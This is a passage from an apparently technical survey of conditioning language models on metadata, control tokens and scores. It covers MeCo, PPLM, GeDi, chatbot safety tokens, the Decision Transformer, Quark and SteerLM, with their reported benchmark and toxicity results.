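A cooldown of 20% gave about the same result (56.8), but 30% gave a lower one (56.2). A standard model trained without metadata needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo used a third less data.

The gain over standard training was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for models with 3 billion and 8 billion. Gao and colleagues trained the largest model on only 80 billion tokens. On two other collections of web text, the 1.6-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 and 0.8 points. Each figure comes from a single run. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of a standard run three times, and the averages varied by about 0.1. Complete runs would probably vary more, since these three shared their first nine tenths.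 The smallest model's gain could therefore be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why all six comparisons favoured MeCo.

The names did not matter for efficiency, since the score was still 56.7 when Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string. The model seems to benefit from information about which documents belong together. Readable names are still more useful for steering, because users can't invent a meaningful new address from random strings.

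After the cooldown, the model still responded to website names. Gao and colleagues invented a name to suit each test, such as "factquizmaster" for a test of general knowledge. Using these names raised MeCo's average score by 0.5 points and the standard model's by 0.1. On common-sense questions without worked examples, MeCo scored 54.7 with no name, 60.9 with a real trivia site's name, and 53.6 with 4chan's, an online board associated with offensive content.

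They also tested for harmful output by generating 4,096 short texts under each condition and scoring them with Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments. With Wikipedia's address in front, MeCo's texts were several times less likely to be toxic than those of a standard model with no address. This was a mild test, because the model started from an empty page and was given no hostile prompts. Gao and colleagues did not study how the method interacts with post-training, so it is unclear whether the effect would persist in a finished assistant.

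### Which labels help, and where to put them

Fan and colleagues confirmed part of this result with 1.5-billion-parameter models. With full web addresses in front of the documents, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion, at least on tests that included worked examples. But when they followed MeCo's schedule, which ends with plain text, the model scored 46.7, the same as with standard training. They suggest that different data, models or test software might explain why their result differs from MeCo's.

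A follow-up by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tested whether the labels for quality and topic had failed to speed up training because they were too coarse. The training data contained only web pages already selected for their educational value, so the quality score had just three levels. The finer version used two digits. For topic and format, a language model wrote free descriptions to replace a fixed scheme of 576 combinations. The researchers also tried placing each label after the document. The table gives average scores on nine tests, where standard training scored 46.7:

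| Label | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed scheme | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that labels in front of the text must be fine-grained to speed up training. This holds within each kind of label, but it does not explain the differences between kinds. The two-digit quality score had 26 possible values, from 25 to 50, yet it helped more than the fixed scheme, which had 576 values. Combining the web address with the finer quality score gave no lasting benefit over using only one of them.

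Another of their results suggests that the information in the label is only part of the explanation. When they put the same five meaningless tokens in front of every document, the score rose to 47.1, even though identical tokens carry no information about a particular document. The model distributed its attention over these tokens differently for good and poor texts, so it may have used them to store its own estimate of quality.

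Attention can also be a misleading guide to which parts of a label help. When the label was a web address, much of the model's attention went to the opening "https", which is the same for nearly every page. Training with "https" alone gave no improvement (a score of 46.6). The website's name alone gave 47.2 and the rest of the address 46.9, so both contributed to the full address's score of 47.7.

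When the label comes after the document, the model learns to classify the text it has just read. This gives the probability p(c | x) directly, whereas Keskar and colleagues computed it with Bayes' rule. Users cannot request anything with a label in this position because it cannot influence the text before it, so this is not conditional training in the sense used here. Models trained with the best labels in this position matched standard training with 20% fewer tokens.

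In the earlier study, Fan and colleagues also amplified the steering effect of their labels at generation. For each possible next token, the model computes one score with the label and one without it, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The two are then combined:

score = score without label + γ · (score with label − score without label)

If γ is 1, this is ordinary conditional generation, and a larger γ exaggerates the label's influence. They had GPT-4o rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, continuations of 50 prompts about health. The model trained with topic and format labels scored 8.01 without a label, 8.26 with one, and 9.07 when γ was also raised to 1.5. A standard model given the same label and γ scored 7.66. But on history prompts, with a high quality score as the label, the standard model did better.

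When γ is too large, the model's output fits the label at the expense of factual accuracy. With γ set to 4 and a label for fashion blogs, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

These two studies tested knowledge, common sense and the quality of continuations, but did not measure harmful output. The evidence on toxicity from this line of work comes from Gao and colleagues.

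*MAPLE* (2026) extended document labels to geography and aimed to improve answers to questions that depend on the user's location. It compared pairs of models trained on 41.9 billion tokens of news, with and without the web address, country and continent in front of each article.

Developers have also used the method on larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token, describes placing a readable line of metadata before every training example. The line gives the content type, language, subject area and source. At first the developers trained the model to predict this line as well as the text. Later they left the line out of the loss, assuming the model had already learned to use it. They say they added the metadata for efficiency, and none of the fields they list grades the text for harm.

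## Control tokens compared with steering at generation time

The Salesforce team had to choose CTRL's control codes before pretraining began, and anyone who wanted a new code had to train the model further. Many researchers instead looked for ways to control a finished model. Generation-time steering does this by changing the model's output as it generates text, without changing its parameters. It was the main alternative to control tokens from 2019 to 2021, and several teams compared the two. The models they tested had at most 2.7 billion parameters and predate assistants that follow written instructions, so the rankings below are mainly of historical interest.

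### Weighted decoding

The simplest kind of steering changes only the scores a program uses to pick the next word. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) calls this weighted decoding and traces it to a 2017 poetry generator. The method takes four steps to pick each word.

1. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a log-probability, as usual.
2. One or more features give each word a number. A feature might be 1 for question words and 0 for all others, or it might measure how rare a word is.
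3. The program multiplies each feature f by a weight λ that the developer has chosen, and adds the results to the log-probability.
4. The words with the highest totals continue the text.

score(w) = log p(w | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + λ₁ f₁(w) + λ₂ f₂(w) + …

Adding to a word's log-probability multiplies its probability. If a feature has the value 1, a weight of 2 makes the word about 7.4 (e²) times as likely relative to the others. A weight of −2 makes it 7.4 times less likely, and a weight of −∞ bans it.

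The developer can change the feature weights without retraining the model. But each feature applies to one word at a time, and most properties that people care about belong to whole sentences. See and colleagues tried to control how often a chatbot asks questions by putting a weight on words such as "how" and "what". A negative weight also discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", and a positive weight could produce strings of question words.

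### Plug and Play Language Models

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, replaced the word features with a small model that rates the whole passage. Their method, PPLM, starts from Bayes' rule, which Keskar and colleagues had used to work back from a text to its source. Here a stands for the attribute the user wants:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

CTRL learned the left side directly, which required a full pretraining run. On the right side, p(x) can be any existing language model, and p(a | x) is a classifier, which takes far less compute to train. The team used a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's general language model. Their sentiment classifier had about a thousand parameters per attribute. For topics, they used only a list of relevant words, which needs no training.

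While GPT-2 writes, it stores several lists of numbers for every earlier token, and its attention mechanism reads them whenever it predicts a new one. PPLM alters these stored numbers. For each new token, the procedure is as follows:

1. GPT-2 processes the text so far, and the attribute model computes how likely the text is to have the attribute.
2. The software works backwards through both networks to find the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each stored number on that likelihood.
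3. It moves the stored numbers a small step in the direction that raises the likelihood. It repeats the first three steps between three and ten times.
4. GPT-2 computes new probabilities from the altered numbers, and the program draws the next token from them.

Let H be the stored numbers, ΔH the total shift so far and g the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH). Each repetition applies the update

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖ᵏ

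where α is the size of the step, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and k controls how far the rule evens out long and short gradients.

Without constraints, this process would soon produce text that scores highly with the classifier but makes no sense. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added two safeguards. One penalizes changes that move the next-token probabilities far from the unaltered model's. The other mixes the altered and unaltered probabilities before drawing a token, with 80% to 95% of the weight on the altered ones.

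PPLM users can set the steering strength, and a strength of zero gives back the original model. They can also combine several attribute models, or reverse the gradient to steer away from an attribute, which is how Dathathri and colleagues reduced toxic output. They report that PPLM matched and often beat CTRL at producing fluent text with the requested attribute. However, generation is slow because every token requires several forward and backward passes through the network.

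### GeDi, a guide trained with control tokens

*GeDi* (2020) combines the two approaches by using one model, trained with control tokens, to guide another. The guide computes the probability of each possible next word under the wanted token and under its opposite. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the text has the wanted property if it continues with that word. Suppose the guide gives an insult a probability of 0.0001 under a "clean" token and 0.02 under a "toxic" one. If clean and toxic text were equally likely beforehand, a text that continues with the insult has a 0.5% chance of being clean, so GeDi lowers the main model's probability for the insult.

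A model trained to generate text usually classifies less accurately than one trained only to classify, at least when there is plenty of data. *GeDi* therefore adds a second term to the guide model's loss to help it tell the right label from the wrong one. It also keeps the ordinary next-token loss, because that probably keeps the word probabilities well calibrated. The main model doesn't need control tokens or retraining.

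Work from 2025 also treats tokens and steering as complementary. Fan and colleagues, for example, pretrained with labels and then amplified the labels' effect during generation. The 2025 and 2026 experiments described in the previous section compared labelled models with unlabelled ones, not with PPLM or weighted decoding. Most everyday steering now relies on prompting and instruction tuning.

### Four properties of a conversation

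See and colleagues compared conditional training with weighted decoding in a chatbot. They tried to control four properties: how much it repeats itself, how specific its replies are, how closely they relate to the other person's last remark, and how often it asks questions. They pretrained the chatbot, a small recurrent network, on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and fine-tuned it on 8,939 conversations in which pairs of people, each playing an assigned character, got to know each other.

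The control labels were added only during fine-tuning, using simple formulas. A reply counted as a question if it contained a question mark. Its specificity was the average rarity of its words, sorted into ten levels. The network received each label as ten numbers with every word it generated, as in Ficler and Goldberg's review generator, because this worked better than putting a single token in the text.

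The team wanted one question-asking setting to serve a whole conversation, much as Sennrich and colleagues had wanted one politeness setting for a whole film. They defined eleven settings and trained each on a different mixture of examples. Under setting 3, for instance, 30% of the example replies contained a question. This left the model to ask questions when they were appropriate. Across the settings, the share of the model's replies that contained a question ranged from 1.4% to 97.7%.

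In one example of controlling specificity, weighted decoding could move the rarity score anywhere from 0.6% to 71.9%, but the replies at the upper end were gibberish. Conditional training moved it only between 16.8% and 24.4%, but every reply made sense.

Conditional training failed on the other two properties. The model hardly learned to relate its replies more closely to the last remark, although each training example carried a label for this. It did not learn to control repetition either, which See and colleagues attributed to the data having too few repetitive examples. Weighted decoding worked for both properties. See and colleagues concluded that a conditioned model learns simple properties of its output, such as the presence of a question mark, but not relations between input and output.

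That is a broad conclusion to draw from one relation in one small network trained on fewer than 9,000 conversations. It could still matter for safety, because the harm in a reply often depends on what came before it. For example, "I agree" is harmless after a remark about the weather but offensive after a racist one.

See and colleagues list several other strengths and weaknesses:

- Conditional training mostly produces well-formed text, while weighted decoding can force a property to appear but may damage the text in doing so.
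- Conditional training requires retraining. Weighted decoding does not, but it is slower in use.
- Conditional training needs examples of the property, while weighted decoding needs only a feature that a program can compute.
- Conditional training can handle properties of whole sentences if they fall into distinct classes. Weighted decoding can use continuous values, but only for single words.

### What people thought of the chatbots

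More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each of 28 versions of the model for six turns and then rated it. The table gives their average enjoyment ratings, from 1 to 4. All the controlled versions use weighted decoding to reduce repetition.

| Version | Method for the added property | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 2.35 |
| Less repetition | – | 2.89 |
| Less repetition, more specific | Weighted decoding | 2.99 |
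| Less repetition, more specific | Conditional training | 3.00 |
| Less repetition, questions in 66% of replies | Conditional training | 3.07 |
| (Human partner) | – | 3.31 |

Reducing repetition made by far the largest difference. The gaps between the controlled versions are small compared with the uncertainty. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so an average over some 100 people has a standard error of about 0.09. Weighted decoding succeeded in producing related replies, where conditional training had failed, but this did not benefit users. The rating fell from 3.01 without this control to 2.88 with a moderate setting and 2.10 with the strongest.

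The top-rated version used conditional training for questions and weighted decoding for repetition. It matched the raw score of the winner of a recent chatbot competition, which was trained on about twelve times as much data. The two methods could also interfere with each other. When the model was set to include a question in every reply, only 79.7% of replies contained one, because the repetition control penalised word pairs such as "do you" that had already occurred.

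In a second test, crowdworkers read two conversations and chose the more interesting chatbot. In 75.5% of comparisons, they preferred a chatbot made more specific by weighted decoding to one that only avoided repetition. The figure was only 56.2% for a chatbot made more specific by conditional training. The two specific chatbots used words of about the same rarity, but the conditioned one asked a question in 17% of its replies and the other in 46%. Specific replies in the training data probably contained fewer questions, so the model learned from one label both to be specific and to ask fewer questions. CTRL's source codes have the same drawback. The shortage of questions may explain part of the gap in preference, though nobody tested this.

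### PPLM and control tokens on the same model

In *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (2020), Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues at Facebook compared PPLM with control tokens on the same 2.7-billion-parameter dialogue model. They wanted to control which of 217 styles the model used, such as "curious", "scholarly" or "angry". They trained a classifier on conversations whose writers had each been given a style to imitate, then used it to label four other sets of conversations. During fine-tuning, they added the tokens to 75% of the examples. They also tested a simpler task, using film reviews and two classes, very positive and very negative.

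| Task | Method | Output with the requested property | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentiments | Control token | 82.2% | 3.0 seconds |
| Two sentiments | PPLM | 76.7% | 69.4 seconds |
| 217 styles | Control token | 7.1% | 1.7 seconds |
| 217 styles | PPLM | 1.7% | 45.6 seconds |

The figure of 7.1% is well above the 0.5% expected by chance, and the same classifier could identify the assigned style of only 13% of human-written replies. In this comparison, the first few words of each generated text also came from a human reply in some arbitrary style. In a separate test, people chatted with the model and tried to pick its style from five options. They were right 34.9% of the time when the model had a style token and 18.2% when it had none. The token also lowered people's rating of how human the model seemed, from 4.10 to 3.77 out of 5.

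PPLM is supposed to take less preparation than fine-tuning with control tokens. For two sentiments it did, as its classifier trained in 0.4 hours while fine-tuning took 10.5. With 217 styles, the classifier took 13.5 hours and fine-tuning took 9.6, although the classifier still needed much less memory. A developer fine-tunes the model only once, whereas PPLM is slow every time anyone uses it.

### A non-toxic token for GPT-2

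Researchers had already used control tokens for politeness and style. In September 2020, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues in Seattle tried them against toxic text in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had language models continue the first half. Perspective API, a commercial classifier for toxic comments, scored both the prompts and the continuations from 0 to 1, and the team counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. They generated 25 continuations per prompt and recorded how often at least one was toxic.

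They tried conditional training on a small scale, by continuing to train a pretrained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on about 150,000 web documents. Each document began with a token marking it as toxic or non-toxic, based on its Perspective score. At generation, they put the non-toxic token before the prompt.

They compared this with four other methods. One continued GPT-2's training on non-toxic documents only, without tokens. A second, called vocabulary shifting, was a form of weighted decoding with a learned toxicity score for each word. A third banned a list of offensive words, and the last was PPLM. The table shows the probability of at least one toxic text:

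| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompt | Non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Control token | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Banned words | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The control token was the least effective of the five methods when the model was given a prompt. Even a list of banned words did slightly better. The scoring somewhat favoured the token, because Perspective, which scored the output, had also labelled the token's training data.

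PPLM's figures look better than they should because it had fewer chances to produce toxic text. It took 14 seconds per text, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues gave it only 10 attempts per prompt instead of 25 and tested it on a tenth of the prompts. They also ran it on a larger GPT-2. With 25 attempts, its figure could have risen from 0.49 to as much as 0.81 for toxic prompts, and from 0.17 to as much as 0.37 for non-toxic prompts. Those upper limits assume that every prompt was equally risky. PPLM would still have beaten the control token, but perhaps not the further training on non-toxic text.

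The comparison between the token and the further training is also uneven, because the further training used a stricter standard for non-toxic text. Only 2.1% of documents in the web collection used for training text have a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher. If the team divided their labelled sample at that score, about 98% of it carried the non-toxic token, so asking for non-toxic text was close to asking for ordinary web text. The further training used only the cleanest 2% of documents, with an average score of 0.021. Much of the further training's advantage may come from this stricter standard, which a token could have represented equally well.

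Gehman and colleagues also tested CTRL with two of its source codes. Without a prompt, CTRL generated clearly less toxic text under the Wikipedia code than under the code for web pages. With toxic prompts, however, the probability of a toxic continuation was 0.82 under the Wikipedia code and 0.85 under the web code. With non-toxic prompts, the figures were 0.44 and 0.50. The prompt largely overrode the code, as the two-source example in the first section would suggest.

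### Safe and unsafe tokens in a chatbot

A month later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, trained a 400-million-parameter dialogue model from scratch on Reddit conversations labeled for safety. They used a classifier to rate each reply for offensive language, then added a "safe" or "unsafe" token to the end of the preceding conversation. This was conditional pretraining for safety three years before the experiments of Korbak and colleagues, although it used only dialogue and was one of many methods in the paper.

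When the model replied to Reddit conversations without a control token, a classifier flagged 16.1% of its replies as offensive. The share was 6.1% with the safe token and 74.4% with the unsafe one. In models trained with style tokens, a few tokens gave lower shares than the safe token, including "calm" (3.8%) and "cheerful" (4.9%), while "hostile" gave 81.4%.

Filtering gave almost the same result as the safe token. When Xu and colleagues removed every training example in which the classifier flagged the reply or its context, the share of flagged replies fell from 15.9% to 5.8%. This discarded 30% of the data, but the model predicted a separate set of polite conversations as well as before. The researchers still worried that a model trained without examples of abuse might respond badly to it. Their models often copied words from the other speaker, so a model trained on clean text could still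 repeat an insult.

The 2.7-billion-parameter model got the safe token only during fine-tuning, and the token had much less effect, reducing the share of flagged replies from 10.0% to 8.0%. A token for avoiding gendered words, such as "he" and "she", reduced the same model's share further, to 5.3%. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether a safety token must be present from the start. The larger model was nearly seven times the size of the smaller one and had already learned milder habits from fine-tuning on polite conversations.

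Banning offensive words during generation barely helped. The share of flagged replies fell from 10.0% to 9.1% with one word list and 7.9% with another, because the model could still be offensive using ordinary words. The team's own method, baked-in safety, kept the offensive remarks in the training data but replaced the replies with a change of subject. After this fine-tuning, the larger model's share of flagged replies fell to 0.9%, but it changed the subject in 66% of its replies to Reddit conversations.

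The hardest test used 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive. Human judges rated the next reply. The table gives the share that they found acceptable:

| Model | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| 400 million parameters, no control token | 62.2% |
| 400 million parameters, "calm" token | 60.0% |
| 400 million parameters, "hostile" token | 21.1% |
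| 2.7 billion parameters, no safety method | 55.0% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, token against gendered words | 55.6% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, baked-in safety | 75.6% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, separate safety classifier | 87.2% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, classifier trained on provocations | 94.4% |

Xu and colleagues did not run this test on the safe token. The "calm" token, which had worked better than the safe token on ordinary Reddit conversations, gave no protection against deliberate provocation. The separate classifiers did best. They checked both sides of the conversation, and the system changed the subject whenever they detected something offensive.

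In one test conversation, a person remarked that women belong in the home, and the standard model answered "They sure do." The reply is not offensive by itself, so a labeller that reads only replies would probably mark it as safe. But missing context explains only some of the failures. The best classifier scored 80.8 out of 100 at detecting offensive messages in these provoked conversations when it read the conversation, and 78.3 when it read each message alone. Classifiers not trained on such provocations scored no higher than 61.5.

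## Conditioning on a score instead of a description

Most of the tokens described so far give a text's language, source or length, but a token can also grade the text. If every training example carries a score, a user can ask for good text by asking for a high score. The toxicity tokens of 2020 were a score with only two values. Researchers in reinforcement learning had recently developed a more general version for programs that play games and control robots.

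### Reward as an input

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, until the task ends. The goal of training is to maximize the return, which is the sum of these rewards. Conventional methods learn to predict the return each action will bring, then pick the action with the highest predicted return.

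Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, made the reward an input instead. His network receives the current state and a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time", and it outputs an action. It learns as follows:

1. The program records a stretch of the agent's behaviour, good or bad.
2. For any two moments in the recording, it adds up the reward that the agent received between them.
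3. It trains the network to output the action taken at the first moment, given the state, the time between the two moments and the reward.
4. It gives the agent a more ambitious command, records what happens and adds the recording to the training data.

The third step is conditional training with actions in place of words. Whatever the agent did, its behaviour is a correct example of how to get the reward it got. A recording of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples, one for each pair of moments. Schmidhuber reports that a pilot version, described in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019), beat traditional methods on some difficult problems.

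### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea with the type of network used in GPT models. Their agent learned only from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything out for itself. They wrote each recording as a sequence of three repeating items:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is a state, a is an action, and R is the remaining return, meaning the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. The model learns to predict each action from everything before it.

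One of their illustrations is finding the shortest path through a network of places, and a smaller version with invented walks shows the mechanism. A traveller can move between A and B, between A and C, between B and C, and from C to the goal. Each step that begins anywhere but the goal earns a reward of −1. The data consist of two aimless walks:

| Walk | Return still to come | Place | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
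| 1 | −3 | A | to B |
| 1 | −2 | B | to C |
| 1 | −1 | C | to the goal |
| 2 | −4 | A | to C |
| 2 | −3 | C | to B |
| 2 | −2 | B | to C |
| 2 | −1 | C | to the goal |

The second walk passes through C twice, once on a pointless detour. The two visits have different returns, so at C a request for −3 leads to B and a request for −1 leads to the goal.

Suppose the user starts at A and asks for a total reward of −3. The model moves to B, as in walk 1. The software subtracts the reward for this move, −1, from the target, which becomes −2. The model then moves to C, the target becomes −1, and the next move reaches the goal. Unlike a control token for text, which usually keeps one value throughout, this target changes with every reward.

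The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on simulated robots, where 100 is expert performance. CQL, a leading conventional method, scored 63.9, and a network that imitated the recordings without seeing any returns scored 46.4. The Decision Transformer was competitive with CQL on three of four Atari games but far behind on the fourth, where it scored 15 to CQL's 104.

Chen and colleagues also compared conditioning with filtering, by training a network to imitate only the best recordings. The two methods did about equally well when data were plentiful. On one set of robot tasks, imitating the best 10% scored 56.7 and the Decision Transformer scored 56.1. Filtering did badly on the much smaller Atari dataset. In Pong, imitating the best 10% scored 2.5, against 106.1 for the Decision Transformer. Ficler and Goldberg's dedicated review models had also had too little data, because each was trained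 on only part of it.

### Good choices and lucky ones

A high return can come from a good decision or from a bad one that got lucky, and training on returns treats both as examples to follow. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a choice between three actions, each taken in a third of the recordings. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that gives 1 half of the time but averages −2.5. The third is a gamble that also has a negative average reward, and it never gives exactly 1.

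Now ask for a return of 1. All the recordings of the safe action qualify, and so do half of those of the first gamble. The model therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. The data includes recordings in which the gamble lost, but conditioning on a score of 1 excludes them.

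*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, by Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), gives the general formula, which is Bayes' rule again. Let β(a | s) be how often the recorded behaviour chose action a in state s, and let g be the requested return. A perfectly trained model chooses a with probability

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

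The model thus favours actions that often led to g, but also actions that were common in the recordings. Suppose a good action wins 90% of the time and appears in 10% of the recordings, while a bad action wins 10% of the time and appears in the other 90%. Wins with the good action then make up 9% of all recordings, and so do wins with the bad action. A model asked to win therefore chooses each action half the time and wins 50% of the time, although it could win 90% of the time by always choosing the good action. Asking for a different result doesn't help, because the only other result is a loss.

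Schmidhuber had foreseen the problem and proposed training on the average reward of an action in a given state, so that a few lucky experiences would not distort the network's training. If chance also affects which state comes next, computing these averages requires dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Using dynamic programming brings back a central part of the conventional methods.

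Paster and colleagues proposed another way of averaging, called ESPER, which sorts the recordings into groups and labels each recording with its group's average return. One network assigns the groups, and another predicts what the environment will do next. The first network is trained to make the groups informative about the agent's actions but useless for the second network's predictions, so a recording's group carries no information about luck. In the gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0, while the Decision Transformer earned about zero. Against a partly random opponent in the game Connect Four, ESPER scored 0.99 and the Decision Transformer scored 0.80.

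Where luck plays no part, the objection disappears. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model finds the best behaviour if every action has a fixed result, the data include the best possible return from each starting point, and the user asks for exactly that return. They also give a limit for environments with a little luck. If an action has an unexpected result with probability at most ε, a share α of the recordings reaches the requested return, and the task has H steps, the average return falls short of the request by no more than

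ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Because of the term 1/α, the guarantee is weaker for rarer scores. If one recording in a hundred reaches the requested return and one action in a hundred has an unexpected result, luck could explain every success in the data, and the formula provides no guarantee.

### A classifier's verdict on the text

The objection largely does not apply when a classifier scores the finished text. The text is the action, and the classifier always gives the same text the same score, so P(g | s, a) in the formula above is either 1 or 0. A perfectly trained model therefore writes only texts that have the requested score. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) treat generation in their language-model method, *Quark*, as a "one-step bandit", meaning a problem with one choice and one score.

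Luck becomes a problem again if the score depends on events outside the text. Votes on a forum post depend on who was reading that day, and a lenient rater gives a poor answer a high grade. A score for a whole conversation also depends on the other person's lines, which the model does not write, so a tactless remark may earn a high score because the other person was patient.

A classifier's mistakes also do harm. If it misses a certain insult, every text with that insult gets a good score, and the model learns that the insult belongs in good text. Averaging over repeated cases, which reduces random error, doesn't help because the classifier makes the same mistake each time.

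### Asking for more than the data contain

Schmidhuber suggests commanding twice the highest reward achieved so far. The formula is undefined for such a request because P(g | s) is zero, so the outcome depends on how the network generalises. Chen and colleagues found that it sometimes generalises well. In the Atari game Seaquest, their model achieved a higher return than any in the data when asked for one. For requests within the range of the data, the achieved return closely followed the requested one in most of their tasks.

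The two walks show how this can fail. The shortest route from A goes through C and has a return of −2, but neither walk took it. In the data, moving from A to C is linked with a return of −4, and moving from A to B with a return of −3. A network that extends this trend to −2 wrongly moves to B. Dynamic programming would find the shortest route, since the data show that C is next to A and that the goal is next to C.

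Researchers call joining good parts from different recordings in this way "stitching". Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that return conditioning cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data. They also construct a task with no element of chance in which only recordings with a very high return reveal the better first move. For a task of H steps, the number of recordings needed grows as 10 to the power of H/2, which is ten billion for 20 steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the inability to stitch as the central limitation of the Decision Transformer and covers variants designed to overcome it.

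For text, a developer can avoid undefined requests by sorting the examples into a few score bands and asking for the top one. But the top band is only as good as the best texts in the data, so to go further the developer needs better texts, which the model itself can generate.

### Quark

Lu and colleagues built this loop for a language model that had already finished pretraining, the large version of GPT-2. To reduce toxicity, they repeated five steps:

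1. **Sample.** The model writes continuations of prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection.
2. **Score.** Perspective API, the classifier used in the 2020 experiments, rates each one.
3. **Sort.** A script ranks all the texts collected so far and divides them into five bands of equal size.
4. **Label.** Each text gets the token for its band, placed in the model's input.
5. **Retrain.** The model trains on texts from all five bands with the ordinary next-token loss. A penalty discourages next-token probabilities that differ much from the original model's.

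From the second round on, the model generates its samples with the top band's token in its input, and users supply the same token after training. The bands are relative, so the score needed to reach the top band rises as the samples improve.

The test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The table shows the probability of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, and the perplexity of the output according to a larger GPT-2. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent text. Lu and colleagues implemented PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for the comparison, and took the other methods' results from an earlier paper.

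| Method | Toxic probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 0.520 | 11.3 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 12.5 |

The classifier that supplied the training scores also evaluated the output, which favours Quark and PPO. Human judges saw a smaller effect. They found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. They saw no difference between Quark and PPO, judging each less toxic than the other in 12% of pairs.

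Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to test what each contributed. When they drew all the samples from the original model, so that the training data never improved, the toxic probability on a validation set rose from 0.035 to 0.183. Much of Quark's success therefore comes from the repeated sampling. Even 0.183 looks much better than the result for Gehman and colleagues' non-toxic token, though the models and prompts differed. One reason may be that Quark's top band is a stricter label, holding only the best fifth of the samples.

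When they trained on the top band alone, toxicity fell further, to 0.014, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the output became much more repetitive. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts in that band. Including the worse texts, marked with their own tokens, evidently helped keep the writing varied.

A user who has the token for the worst band can also use it to request toxic text. Lu and colleagues point out that a developer can delete the numbers that represent this token before releasing the model. They expect this to make toxic output less likely, but not impossible.

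### SteerLM and several scores at once

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave each answer seven grades instead of one. The Nvidia team used the method to turn a pretrained model with 43 billion parameters into an assistant. Unlike the pretraining study by Korbak and colleagues, published the same year, *SteerLM* applied the labels only in post-training.

The grades run from 0 to 9 and cover quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. The team first trained a model to predict them, using conversations that volunteers had already rated. They then used this labeller to grade a further 349,000 conversations, and trained a second model to answer a prompt given a set of grades. They prompted this second model for answers of quality 9, graded what it wrote with the labeller, and trained it again on the graded answers. This last step is one round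 of the loop in Quark.

GPT-4 graded each model's answers to 80 questions against those of ChatGPT 3.5, whose score was set at 100%. Fine-tuning on the volunteers' conversations without their grades gave 79.7%, and adding the grades raised this to 96.2%. The full SteerLM method reached 104.2%, but its final round of sampling added only half a point. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, and SteerLM's were about 60% longer than ChatGPT's. Twelve human judges also preferred SteerLM, but the margins of error overlapped.

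The grades gave weaker control over toxicity. The team took 100 conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot into highly inappropriate answers, and set the toxicity grade to four values. Perspective API scored the answers:

| Toxicity grade requested | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The scores follow the order of the grades, but even the highest grade produced mostly mild text. ChatGPT 3.5, which has no such setting, scored 0.066. The humour setting had a less gradual effect. When asked for a joke, the model told one at grade 9, and at grade 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any.

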